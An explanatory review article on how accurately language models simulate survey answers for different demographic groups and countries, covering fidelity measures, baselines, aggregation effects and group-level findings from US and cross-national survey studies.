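# Why language models simulate some groups of people more accurately than others, and what that does to collective decisions

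## How people are simulated and how fidelity to a group is measured

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Because the training text contains the opinions of many people, a model can also answer in the manner of someone the user describes, such as a retired Catholic woman in Ohio or a student in Addis Ababa. This description is called a persona prompt, and a model that answers under one in place of a person or type of person is called a simulated respondent.

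Market researchers use simulated respondents to test messages and estimate demand, and survey researchers use them to pilot questionnaires. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) lists political uses, including estimating the preferences of people who abstain and supporting deliberation and collective decisions. A simulated respondent whose answers count in such a decision is an AI representative.

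Language models simulate some groups of people more accurately than others. If simulated answers are used to make a decision, errors concentrated in one group can change the result, and a good average score may hide those errors. Researchers therefore have to measure simulation fidelity separately for each group. Simulation fidelity is how closely simulated answers match those of the people they represent. The several measures in use can give conflicting results for the same set of answers.

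### From a description to a group result

A persona prompt can be very short. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,420 demographic groups in 59 countries with lines such as "Your age falls into the 18–24 range" and "You are from Ethiopia". They then asked three trivial questions, such as "What is 1+1?", to show the model the answer format without hinting at any opinion. The real question followed, taken from the international World Values Survey, with lettered options and an instruction to reply with one letter. They also tried writing the persona in the first person, in the third person, as a list of attributes and as a model-written paragraph. Average accuracy varied by less than 1.3% across the formats.

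Researchers then have to turn the model's replies into data. One way is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, which can vary because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, drew 500 answers per question and treated a reply that matched none of the options as a non-response.

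Reading the model's token probabilities takes less computation than sampling many answers. Before a model outputs a letter, it computes how probable each possible token is. Jian and colleagues requested the 20 most probable first tokens, kept the option letters among them and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. In a check on four models, the resulting distributions closely matched those from 100 sampled answers, with a mean similarity of 0.980 out of 1. They claim this only for questions with fixed options. Token probabilities are also not always available. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, report that Anthropic's interface does not expose them and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejects requests for them.

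Rennard and Xypolopoulos mostly used another method, asking the model to distribute 1,000 imaginary people of the given kind over the answer options. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared this kind of request with a request for one answer. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US attitudes, asking for a distribution brought the overall split of answers closer to the real one for all four models tested. Measured fidelity therefore depends partly on how researchers question the model.

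The last step, aggregation, can create its own errors. If a model gives each of 100 voters a 0.6 probability of choosing a certain candidate, averaging the probabilities gives the candidate 60 votes, but assigning every voter the more probable choice gives 100. Qi and colleagues query the model several times per voter and take the majority. They point out that a voter's vote then changes only when the probability crosses 0.5.

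### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) did much to popularize the method with *Out of One, Many*. They used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, and the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. For each survey participant, they wrote a first-person backstory giving race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and a few other facts. They ended it with the unfinished sentence "In 2016, I voted for" and compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the two candidates' names.

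GPT-3's estimates of the Republican share of the two-party vote were close to the survey's: 0.391 against 0.404 in 2012, 0.432 against 0.477 in 2016, and 0.472 against 0.412 in 2020. When Argyle and colleagues converted each probability into a vote using a cutoff of 0.50, between 85% and 89% of the simulated votes matched the participant's own.

They called the underlying property algorithmic fidelity: the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context in a model mirror those within a range of human groups. On this view a model holds many distributions of opinion, one for each kind of person, and the prompt selects among them. That suggested a remedy for the skewed make-up of internet text. Write B for a backstory and V for a vote. The overall vote is then

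P(V) = Σ P(V given B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

The mix of people in the training text, P(B), differs from that of almost any electorate. A researcher can replace it with the mix in a representative survey, a procedure that Argyle and colleagues named silicon sampling. The other factor, P(V given B), still comes from the model. If it is accurate for some backstories but not others, even a perfectly representative set of personas will not correct the total.

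Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for algorithmic fidelity. Readers should be unable to tell generated answers from human ones, and they should be able to infer the persona from the answer. The answer should follow naturally from the prompt, and the links between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data. The paper sets no numerical thresholds, and it states that such fidelity does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual. Comparing groups, or letting simulated votes count in a decision, requires a more exact measure.

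### The measures

In the table, p is the real share of a group that gives an answer and q is the simulated share. The letters a and b mark two groups, and K is the number of answer options.

| Measure | Formula | Perfect value |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | people whose simulated answer equals their own ÷ all people | 1 |
| Signed group error | q − p | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), summed over options, with m = (p + q)/2 | 0 |
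| Wasserstein distance, scaled | Σ abs(Q − P) ÷ (K − 1), where P and Q are the shares up to each option in order, the last left out | 0 |
| Spread retained | standard deviation of simulated answers ÷ standard deviation of real answers | 1 |
| Gap amplification | (q for a − q for b) ÷ (p for a − p for b) | 1 |
| Coefficient of variation | standard deviation of the groups' accuracies ÷ their mean | 0 |

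In a group of 100 people split evenly between yes and no, a model with 90% individual accuracy gets ten people wrong. If all ten said no and the model predicted yes, the simulated group splits 60–40 in favor of yes. If five errors run in each direction, the simulated group splits 50–50, matching the real group.

| Simulated answers | Split | Individual accuracy | Signed group error | Jensen–Shannon | Spread retained |
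|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten "no" turned into "yes" | 60–40 | 90% | +10 points | 0.007 | 0.98 |
| Five turned each way | 50–50 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twenty-five turned each way | 50–50 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Everybody answers "yes" | 100–0 | 50% | +50 points | 0.311 | 0 |

The two measures can disagree because individual accuracy falls with the sum of the errors in the two directions, whereas signed group error depends on their difference. The size of a group's signed error can therefore be anything from zero to its share of wrong answers. If accuracy in a group is 85%, its simulated vote can be anywhere from exactly right to 15 points off. Only the difference affects a vote count. But someone whose AI representative casts a single ballot for them will care about individual accuracy, and the third row should worry them because accuracy there is no better than a coin flip.

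Signed errors can also cancel between groups, so the population total looks accurate. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented electorate in which individual accuracy is 85% and the overall error is 3 points, but the error for one group is 14 points. They report each group's error and use the largest absolute error as their main measure of fairness.

When a question has more than two options, researchers compare whole distributions of answers. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how different two distributions are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. It ignores the order of the options. Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, measures what share of the answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose everyone in a group answers "strongly agree" on a five-point scale. A model that predicts everyone will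 answer "agree" and a model that predicts everyone will answer "strongly disagree" both have a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 1. Wasserstein distance, scaled to a maximum of 1, is 0.25 for the first model and 1 for the second, which is closer to how most people would judge the errors.

A small Jensen–Shannon divergence can correspond to a large difference in opinion. In the first row of the example, a ten-point shift, enough to turn a tie into a landslide, produces a divergence of only 0.007. When Chen and colleagues asked for distributions on the General Social Survey, they obtained mean divergences of 0.011 to 0.023, which they describe as essentially the human distribution. On an evenly split yes/no question, a divergence of 0.011 corresponds to a shift of about 12 points.

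Spread retained measures a different fault, where the model gets the middle of a group roughly right but makes its members too much alike. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, tested models on an unpublished Korean experiment about buying instant noodles. Some models matched the human means well but produced distributions further from the human ones than a crude baseline did. How the researcher puts the question also affects the spread. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compares two simulation frameworks on 1,680 distributions from a US political survey and reports fairly accurate standard deviations for one and a poorer match for the other.

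Gap amplification is the simulated difference between groups divided by the real difference. Rennard and Xypolopoulos give an example from a question about worry over paying bills. To match the answers of the whole population, 22% of people earning $100,000 or more would have to change their answer. In the simulation by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 55% would, so the model exaggerated the difference 2.5 times. On another question, the real difference between Hispanic respondents and the average American was 23%, but the model gave exactly the same answers for both, so the amplification was zero. A model's default answer is the one it gives when the persona has little effect.

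Chen and colleagues use a related index, the share of all variation in answers that group membership explains, and subtract the human value from the model's. The index depends on both the gap between groups and the spread within them, so a high value can come from groups pushed apart, members made too similar, or both. For example, if two equally large groups have averages one scale point apart and a standard deviation of 1.5 within each, membership explains 10% of the variation. If the standard deviation is halved and the averages stay the same, membership explains 31%. Chen and colleagues also report the ratio of the largest gaps between groups, which is easier to interpret.

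All of these measures treat one question at a time. Williams and colleagues studied how answers to different questions correlate, for instance whether groups that value family more also value authority more. They compared persona prompting with models trained on text from particular groups. The trained models came closer to the real share of people giving each answer. Persona prompting reproduced the correlations slightly better, but neither method reproduced them well.

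The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how unequal a model's accuracy is across groups. Jian and colleagues define accuracy as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence and compute the coefficient over 59 countries. Values for nine models run from 0.029 to 0.055. They look negligible partly because the formula divides by mean accuracy, which is large. GLM-4-9B, the most accurate model they tested, has a mean accuracy of 0.739 and a coefficient of 0.049. Dividing the same standard deviation by its mean error gives about 0.14. The coefficient also doesn't identify which countries are simulated poorly. A model that is equally poor for every country gets the best possible score, 0, so Jian and colleagues report average accuracy as well.

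### Three checks before believing a score

A score needs to be compared with a baseline that ignores demographics. The simplest baseline gives everybody the most common answer to the question. This is very hard to beat in a lopsided group, because if 95% of the group vote the same way, guessing that vote for everyone is 95% accurate. *Out of One, Many* reports, for example, that GPT-3's simulated votes for the 2016 election matched those of 95% of liberals and 87% of the whole sample, but the correlation between simulated and real votes was lower among liberals (0.73) than in the whole sample (0.92).

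For comparison, Chen and colleagues add a lookup table that returns the usual answer of people with the same demographics, estimated from respondents who are not in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the distribution prompt and the lookup table both predicted 58.9% of individual answers in the General Social Survey. Without that comparison, the model's accuracy could be mistaken for evidence of insight into individuals.

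Running the model without a persona is just as useful, because it shows what the persona contributes. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), adding a persona to Llama-2-13B, an older open model from Meta, moved one similarity score from 0.365 to 0.370 for people in their twenties and from 0.374 down to 0.360 for people in their fifties. Random guessing scored about 0.28, so the model had nearly all of its advantage over guessing without a persona. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports a similar result. Swapping the whole identity in the prompt changed a model's predictions by an amount equal to less than 2% of their error.

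Some people also change their answer when asked the same question two weeks later, and a model can't be expected to predict which ones will. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park (2024) built over 1,000 digital twins, each simulating one real person from that person's interview or earlier answers, and had the participants repeat the survey after two weeks. The well-known 85% figure from this work is the twins' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a ratio of 0.85 means that the twins match 68%.

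Correcting for self-consistency matters when comparing groups, because a group whose members change their answers more often will look harder to simulate even when the model is no worse at simulating them. Each group needs its own retest, since dividing by the sample's overall consistency does not remove this bias. The public dataset Twin-2K-500, which *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses, makes such tests possible because 2,058 Americans repeated 17 experimental tasks in a later wave. A model's accuracy can also exceed people's self-consistency. Someone who says yes 70% of the time, independently on each occasion, agrees with their earlier answer in 58% of cases, while a model that always predicts yes is right in 70%.

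Even a perfect simulation can appear wrong about a small group because small samples are noisy. If half of a large population supports something, the share in a random sample of 20 will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, compared with less than 2 in a sample of 1,000. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) measured this effect directly by scoring held-out real people as if a model had produced their answers. Their answers scored about 0.83, short of a perfect score.

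Rennard and Xypolopoulos split each real group into random halves and compared them. To make the halves match, 7.9% of answers would have had to change for groups defined by one trait, 12.0% for two traits and 14.7% for three. Models' measured error was highest, at 0.277, on unusual combinations such as Republican atheists, but 0.099 of that was noise from the small number of such people in the survey. The remaining 0.178 was below the average for common combinations. Noise does not explain all of the error, since every model's error stayed well above the difference between the halves.

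Studies set different minimum group sizes. Jian and colleagues keep groups of more than 10 respondents, Rennard and Xypolopoulos require at least 20, and Qi and colleagues leave out groups with fewer than 30. Qi and colleagues also call a group misrepresented only if the 95% confidence interval of its signed error excludes zero. This test is more useful than a minimum size alone, which doesn't show how much of a difference between two groups is due to chance.

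### Equal fidelity and equal answers

Fairness in hiring or lending often means treating groups alike, but this standard doesn't work for simulated voters because groups differ in their views. Qi and colleagues warn that an intervention that makes predictions more equal across groups can increase misrepresentation. Jian and colleagues likewise ask for comparable accuracy across populations, and say that this does not mean identical responses or smaller differences between peoples than really exist.

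Suppose two equally large groups support a proposal at 80% and 40%. A model that predicts 60% for both erases the difference between them and is wrong about each by 20 points. A model that predicts 90% and 30% exaggerates the difference by half. One that predicts 40% and 80% gets the size of the difference right but reverses the groups. All three models correctly put total support at 60%. Each model's absolute error is also the same for both groups, so an inequality index built on those errors would show perfect equality.

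da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, construct a similar case with three groups, in which the faulty models also have nearly identical accuracy. To separate them they compute the ratio of simulated to real distances between groups, a form of gap amplification, and then a structure score for whether the groups that are close together in reality are also close in the simulation. Over 164 combinations of model version, question and way of reading the answer, median accuracy was about 0.83 out of 1, and the median structure score was about 0.06.

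## Surveys within the United States: age, religion, race, ideology and place

Comparing groups within one country requires a survey that records which groups each respondent belongs to. In the United States, the Pew Research Center runs the American Trends Panel, a standing sample of randomly selected adults who answer questions on subjects from gun laws to health. Four of the studies below, dated from 2023 to 2026, compare models' answers with the panel's.

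### The first large comparison

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 of the panel's polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, trained only to predict internet text. The other five were also trained on human examples or ratings. The study compared each model's answer probabilities with the real answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. The score is 1 minus the scaled Wasserstein distance, averaged over the questions, so a perfect match scores 1.

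In the first test, which gave the models no persona, all 60 groups resembled the US public more closely than any model did. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change. The base models came closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics, while OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income people. All nine models scored low on similarity to people aged 65 and over, widowed people and people who often attend religious services.

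The differences between groups were small compared with the error that all groups shared. With text-davinci-003, the most recent OpenAI model in the test, scores by ideology ranged from 0.661 for very conservative people to 0.721 for liberals, where 1 is a perfect match. Liberals were therefore 0.279 short of a perfect match, and very conservative people were 0.06 further from it.

A low score without a persona means that the model's default answers differ from the group's, but the model might still simulate the group well once a prompt describes it. Santurkar and colleagues therefore ran a second test, using 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, including Republicans, Asian Americans and Jewish Americans. They supplied the group's identity as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biographical statement, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. For each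 question they kept the prompt version whose answers came closest to the group's real ones. This favors the models, since a researcher without the real answers cannot pick the best prompt.

Most models other than ada, a small base model, moved somewhat closer to the groups. But they usually moved closer to all groups by a similar amount, so the groups they had matched worst were still matched less well than the others. None of the disparities disappeared, though text-davinci-002 came closest to matching all groups equally well. All nine models are long out of date, and the finding needs to be confirmed on newer ones.

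### Wrong level, lost spread, lost differences

A single similarity score combines three separate errors: the wrong level of support, too little variation in answers within a group, and differences between groups that are too small, too large or reversed.

In Pew's evaluation of simulated polling, some of the simulated percentages were clearly wrong. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the researchers built a digital twin for each panelist they included from three survey waves, between 3,398 and 6,700 people per wave. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the questionnaires. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) gives the percentages of real and simulated people who approved of President Trump's job performance.

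| Group | Real, January 2026 | Simulated, January | Real, April 2026 | Simulated, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 46 | 34 | 46 |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 72 | 88 | 69 | 88 |

The simulation was nearly right about Democrats but overstated approval among Republicans by 16 points in January and 19 in April. Republicans' real approval had been 84% in January 2025 and had since fallen, while the simulated figure stayed at 88%. Pew Research Center found such errors especially when circumstances had changed after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. A group whose opinions are changing can therefore be harder to simulate than one with stable opinions, even if the training text covers both equally well.

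Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) shows that simulated answers varied less than real ones on another set of questions about Trump. Asked how well "keeps his promises" describes him, 16% of real adults said very well, 22% fairly well, 21% not too well and 40% not at all well. The simulated shares were 5%, 48%, 44% and 3%. Scored from 1 to 4, the simulated answers have about 57% of the standard deviation of the real ones. On other questions, simulated respondents were nearly unanimous. For example, 98% said that China benefits more than the United States from trade between them, compared with 42% of real adults.

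These figures measure the spread of answers across the whole population, which includes the differences between groups. On any question where a simulation also exaggerates those differences, the spread within each group must shrink by more than these figures show.

Santurkar and colleagues had seen an extreme version of this in text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its answers resembled the most common views among liberals and moderates, and its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%. A researcher who checked only whether the model picked the most common answer among Democrats would have rated it highly representative of them.

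In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) studied differences between groups using two surveys of US respondents. One was a 2019 wave of the Pew panel on economic inequality, from which they took 1,000 people and 63 questions. The other was the 2023 module of the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) on national identity and citizenship, with 1,513 people and 27 questions. They gave eleven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, eight of each person's answers and, in some runs, a 15-item demographic record of that person. The models then predicted the person's remaining answers.

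Wang and colleagues gave the same information to a regression, a conventional statistical model, trained on other panelists' answers to each question. Those answers give the regression an advantage over the language models, and it works only for questions that real people have already been asked. But it shows how much of a group difference can be predicted from the available information.

The researchers then took every pair of groups whose real answers differed by at least 5 points and by more than sampling error could explain. There were 1,281 such differences in the Pew survey and 1,268 in the ISSP. The median model reproduced 22.6% of the Pew differences without the demographic record and 41.8% with it. Most of the rest were missing from the simulated answers, and about one in nine of the differences that did appear were in the wrong direction. The median gap amplification was 0.21 in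 both surveys, so a real difference of 20 points typically shrank to about 4. The regression's gap amplification was 0.74 in the Pew survey and 0.55 in the ISSP.

How much survived depended heavily on the question's subject. Wang and colleagues sorted the Pew questions into those about people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, and those about attitudes, such as views on what the government should do. They call this split exploratory because they based it on the wording of the questions.

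| Real differences between groups | Share the median language model reproduced | Share the regression reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances, all 474 differences | 76% | 92% |
| Attitudes, all 807 differences | 22% | 77% |
| Circumstances, 20 points or more | 92% | 99% |
| Attitudes, 20 points or more | 34% | 94% |

A person's income predicts their savings much better than it predicts their view of the state. This may explain why the models do well on circumstances, since a further test found that they rely mostly on the demographic labels in the prompt. Wang and colleagues combined each person's eight answers with somebody else's demographic record. The simulated answers reproduced 36% of the real Pew differences when sorted by the false record, and 12% when sorted by the people's true groups.

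For example, Americans with household incomes of $100,000 or more are 45 percentage points more likely than those with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. The median model produced a 51-point gap between people whose prompts showed those two incomes, but only a 2-point gap between people who actually had them. A simulated sample can therefore reproduce a familiar group difference without using anything specific to the people in it.

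The flattening also occurs when models don't see a person's earlier answers. When Wang and colleagues removed those answers for seven models, leaving something close to an ordinary persona prompt, the models reproduced 40% of the differences in the Pew survey and 34% in the ISSP, about as many as before. Larger models did somewhat better: in each of five model families, the larger version reproduced between 6 and 18 percentage points more of the Pew differences than the smaller one. The best models, counting three commercial ones that included GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, reached about 60%, compared with 82% for the regression.

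### Flattened or exaggerated?

Pew's evaluation seems to contradict this. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. The approval ratings above fit this pattern. In January the real gap between the parties was 66 points and the simulated gap was 81, a gap amplification of 1.23.

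Part of the disagreement comes from aggregation, which can distort the gap between groups as well as a total. Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, but a model gives each member of the first group a 0.55 probability of supporting it and each member of the second 0.45. Averaging these probabilities shrinks the gap from 30 points to 10. If each simulated person instead gives the more probable answer, everyone in the first group supports the policy and everyone in the second opposes it, so the same model widens the gap to 100 points.

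Wang and colleagues, who averaged probabilities, note that taking one answer per person, as Pew did with its twins, can turn a common attitude into a nearly unanimous one. da Silva and colleagues advise against comparing studies on this point unless they obtained the answers in the same way. In their data, from the World Values Survey in five countries, 43 of 52 runs with unmodified models shrank the differences between groups and nine enlarged them. All nine concerned religious attendance or trust in other people, and only one produced a pattern of differences that even weakly resembled the real one.

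Party labels strongly affect models' answers, while religious and ethnic labels often have little effect or the wrong one. The same model could therefore overstate the differences between Republicans and Democrats and understate those between Catholics and atheists.

### Age

The claim that models represent older people badly comes mainly from the unprompted test by Santurkar and colleagues. They point out that, in OpenAI's published account of an earlier tuned model, almost none of the workers who supplied training feedback were over 65. That can't fully explain the result, because the base models were trained without such feedback and also scored low for this group.

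Newer studies suggest a broader problem with age. In the Pew survey that Wang and colleagues used, about a fifth of the age differences in the simulated answers ran in the opposite direction from the real ones. *Readable, Faithful, Used*, which tested the open model Mistral-7B, gives an example of flattening. On one question, real respondents aged 18 to 29 and 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but swapping the whole persona moved the model's answer by 1.7 points.

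da Silva and colleagues combined accuracy, the size of group differences and their structure into one score from 0 to 1. On average, the best- and worst-simulated age groups were 0.287 apart, while men and women were only 0.054 apart. These results are good evidence that fidelity varies with age. They are weaker evidence that people over 65 always come last.

### Religion

Religion produced some of the largest losses in the study by Wang and colleagues. The median gap amplification was 0.63 for differences between religious groups in their circumstances, such as savings, and 0.00 for differences in their attitudes. About a quarter of the religious differences that appeared in the simulated answers were in the wrong direction.

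One Pew question was whether the federal government is responsible for ensuring an adequate retirement income. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that it is not. In seven of the eleven models, simulated atheists gave this answer more often than simulated Catholics, even though the prompts stated each person's religion. A stereotype of atheists as less traditional doesn't clearly favor either answer, and economic questions may be a harder test of how well models simulate religious groups than questions on abortion or prayer.

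When the prompt left out religion, the share of religious differences that the median model reproduced fell from 23% to 13%, while the regression still reproduced half of them from the remaining information. Other facts about a person evidently carry a good deal of information about religious differences, but the language models made little use of it.

How accurately models simulate religious people also varies by topic, which an average over many topics can hide. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, whose default answers were liberal on most subjects, came closer to conservatives on religion.

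### Race and ethnic origin

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) lists Black adults among the groups for which Pew's simulation was especially prone to error. In the two surveys that Wang and colleagues analyzed, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a federal priority. Seven of the eleven models missed most of this gap, putting the two groups within 5 points of each other even though the prompt stated the person's race. The regression produced a gap of 17 points.

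The ISSP results for ethnic origin were worse. The median gap amplification was 0.01, and almost half of the differences that the models did produce were in the wrong direction. For example, real respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to say that American ancestry is important for being truly American, but six models predicted the opposite. The regression never reversed this difference, so the error did not come from the survey answers. Wang and colleagues consider the error consistent with associations that models pick up from text.

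*Readable, Faithful, Used* looked for the source of such errors inside Mistral-7B. It compared 169 groups, each defined by two traits, such as Asian Hindus or young Democrats. For every pair of groups, it measured the distance between their real survey answers and the distance between the model's internal activity when it processed each group's description. A high correlation between the two sets of distances means that the model represents groups as similar when their survey answers are similar.

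After corrections for selecting the best results, the correlation was 0.59 to 0.63 for groups defined by age and party, and 0.21 to 0.32 for groups defined by race and religion. Race-based results also depended more on the wording of the prompt. At the most accurate location for race and religion, the correlation was 0.16 with one version of the prompt and 0.45 with another. Race and religion were also the weakest combination in a second family of models.

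This finding concerns internal representations, which do not necessarily determine the answers. The internal match was also fairly weak for groups defined by race and ideology, yet the experiment's clearest evidence that changing the internal identity signal changes the answers came from those groups. The persona's effect on the answers was uneven too. Using the right identity instead of a wrong one reduced the error by 0.019 for education and income, by 0.018 for race and ideology and by only 0.003 for race and religion. Even the larger reductions were slight compared with the model's average error of around 0.37. An instruction-tuned version of the model responded a little more, with a full change of identity moving its predictions by 3.9% of their error.

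### Party and ideology

Models use party more readily than any other trait. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested 18 models on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a US survey with more than 17,000 respondents. They found that the models relied heavily on party across all the issues and used the other traits much less accurately. Changing only the order of the facts in a prompt could move estimated public support by ten points or more.

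Accuracy dropped substantially for rarer groups such as Black Republicans. A model that relies on party has little information to predict from when a person's race and party suggest different opinions. Some of the drop could come from small samples, since Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that noise accounted for much of the extra error on unusual combinations. But the drop still undermines one of the main arguments for simulated respondents, that they can stand in for people whom pollsters struggle to reach.

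Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found a similar dependence on politics in an earlier study, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas with demographic and political traits and asked how the personas felt about various social and political groups. According to Shor and colleagues' summary, the simulated totals were accurate but the links between people's traits and their opinions were not. The simulation overstated polarization and partisans' certainty, and it did worse when the prompt left out party and ideology. Argyle and colleagues, among others, got good results for simulated votes using descriptions that included both.

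Santurkar and colleagues found a liberal lean in the default answers of OpenAI's tuned models, but the errors for Republicans do not all run in that direction. In Pew's test, the simulated Republicans were more favorable to Trump than real Republicans were, and this raised his simulated approval among all adults to 46%, when the real figure was 34%.

### Education and income

In the unprompted test by Santurkar and colleagues, the base model ada matched people earning under $30,000 best (0.833) and people earning $100,000 or more worst (0.807). The newer text-davinci-003 reversed that order, scoring 0.692 for the lower earners and 0.708 for the higher earners, and it matched every income group less closely than ada did. The pattern by education changed direction in a similar way between OpenAI's base and tuned models.

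Income is one of the traits that models simulate best when given personas. Wang and colleagues found a median gap amplification of 0.71 for household income in the Pew survey, and fewer than one in ten of the income differences that appeared were reversed. The survey's subject, economic inequality, probably helped, because many of the questions concern assets and debts that follow directly from income.

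Evidence on education alone is less detailed. Shor and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Qu and Wang in which models predicted the opinions of educated, upper-class, liberal White men in the United States more accurately than those of other groups. This finding combines several traits, so we can't tell from it how much education contributes.

### Place

There is little direct evidence on rural Americans. The main results of these studies separate people by age, religion, race, party and income, but do not compare rural and urban respondents. The closest finding is that, of the nine models Santurkar and colleagues tested, AI21's tuned model was the best at adapting to Southerners. This is weak evidence about rural people, in the South or elsewhere.

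The errors for older, religious or Republican people are not enough to work out the error for rural people, even though these groups make up a large part of the rural population. A rural Republican and a suburban Republican may disagree about farm subsidies or public transport, and a model that relies on party would give both the same answer. Only a survey that records where people live can show whether a model makes this mistake.

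### Groups far from the average

In many of these results, a group may appear to be simulated badly only because its views are far from the model's default answer, whichever group it is. Suppose the persona has little effect and the model gives every group the same answer, with 50% in favor of a proposal. Its error is then 5 points for a group whose real support is 55%, and 35 points for a group whose real support is 85%.

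Boelaert and colleagues found in 2025 that a group's distance from the model's average answer largely explained the model's error for that group. Da Silva and colleagues reproduced and extended that study. They built a baseline that ignores demographics and predicts the average answer of all groups for every group. It was at least as accurate as the language model in 157 of 164 runs. *Readable, Faithful, Used* reports a similar result for Americans grouped by age and party. Predicting the mean answer of the other groups gave an average error of 0.133, compared with 0.300 for Mistral-7B's answers.

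Both baselines use real answers to the question at issue. A language model doesn't have those answers, so the baselines don't show that a researcher without survey data could do better than the model.

The relevant measure is a group's distance from the model's default answer, which may be far from the national average. In the test by Santurkar and colleagues, every group was closer to the national average than any model was. A group with ordinary views can therefore be far from the default.

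Distance doesn't explain everything. A model that gives everybody the same answer produces no difference between Catholics and atheists, so it cannot reverse the real one. The reversals Wang and colleagues counted were too large to be sampling error, so they must have another cause. The size of a real difference also doesn't predict whether a model reproduces it. Among differences of 20 points or more, the median model reproduced 92% of those in people's circumstances but only 34% of those in their attitudes.

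The opinions of religious and ethnic groups were partly predictable. Where the language models' median gap amplification was near zero, the regression used the same facts about each person and recovered between 0.45 and 0.67 of the real gap.

In the January Trump approval figures, Democrats were 31 points below the national average and Republicans were 35 points above it, so using the average for both groups would have produced errors of those sizes. The simulation's errors were 1 point for Democrats and 16 for Republicans, or 3% and 46% of the errors from using the average. In April the percentages were 10% and 54%. The simulation was much worse for Republicans, although the two parties were about equally far from the average. These results cover one question and one model, but the same calculation works for any group and question. A result near 100% means that the persona added nothing,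 and a result above 100% means that the simulation was less accurate than the average.

The right fix depends on which error the model makes. If it gives every group nearly the same answer, making it respond more strongly to the persona could bring its answers closer to the groups' real positions, but if it puts atheists and Catholics in the wrong order, a stronger response would move its answers for both further from the truth.

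## Surveys across countries: which populations are simulated worst

Opinions usually differ more between countries than between groups within a country. Jian and colleagues compared real answers to the World Values Survey from groups that differed in only one trait. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.478 for country, 0.288 for education, 0.281 for income, 0.272 for age and 0.214 for gender. A model that gives everyone much the same default answer will therefore tend to make larger errors across countries than across groups of Americans.

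Researchers have compared models' answers with the opinions of people in different countries since at least 2023, when Durmus and colleagues published *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Jian and colleagues note that most research since then, including the 2024 study by Qu and Wang, covers only the United States or a small set of countries. These are too few countries to show which kinds models simulate badly.

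### Accuracy in 59 countries

Jian and colleagues used 160 questions that the World Values Survey asked in all 59 countries between 2017 and 2022. Each persona combined a country with two traits from gender, age, education and income. The researchers averaged accuracy within each of 11 subject areas, such as religion, trust and migration, and weighted the areas equally. They tested nine open-weight models, none newer than 2024.

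The table shows six of them. The inequality index is the coefficient of variation across countries, so 0 would mean equal accuracy everywhere. The last two columns are calculated from the difference and the ratio between the best and worst countries, which Jian and colleagues report.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Inequality index | Worst country | Best country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 0.0486 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
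| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.0286 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.628 | 0.0451 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.623 | 0.0450 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.0546 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 | 0.0526 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

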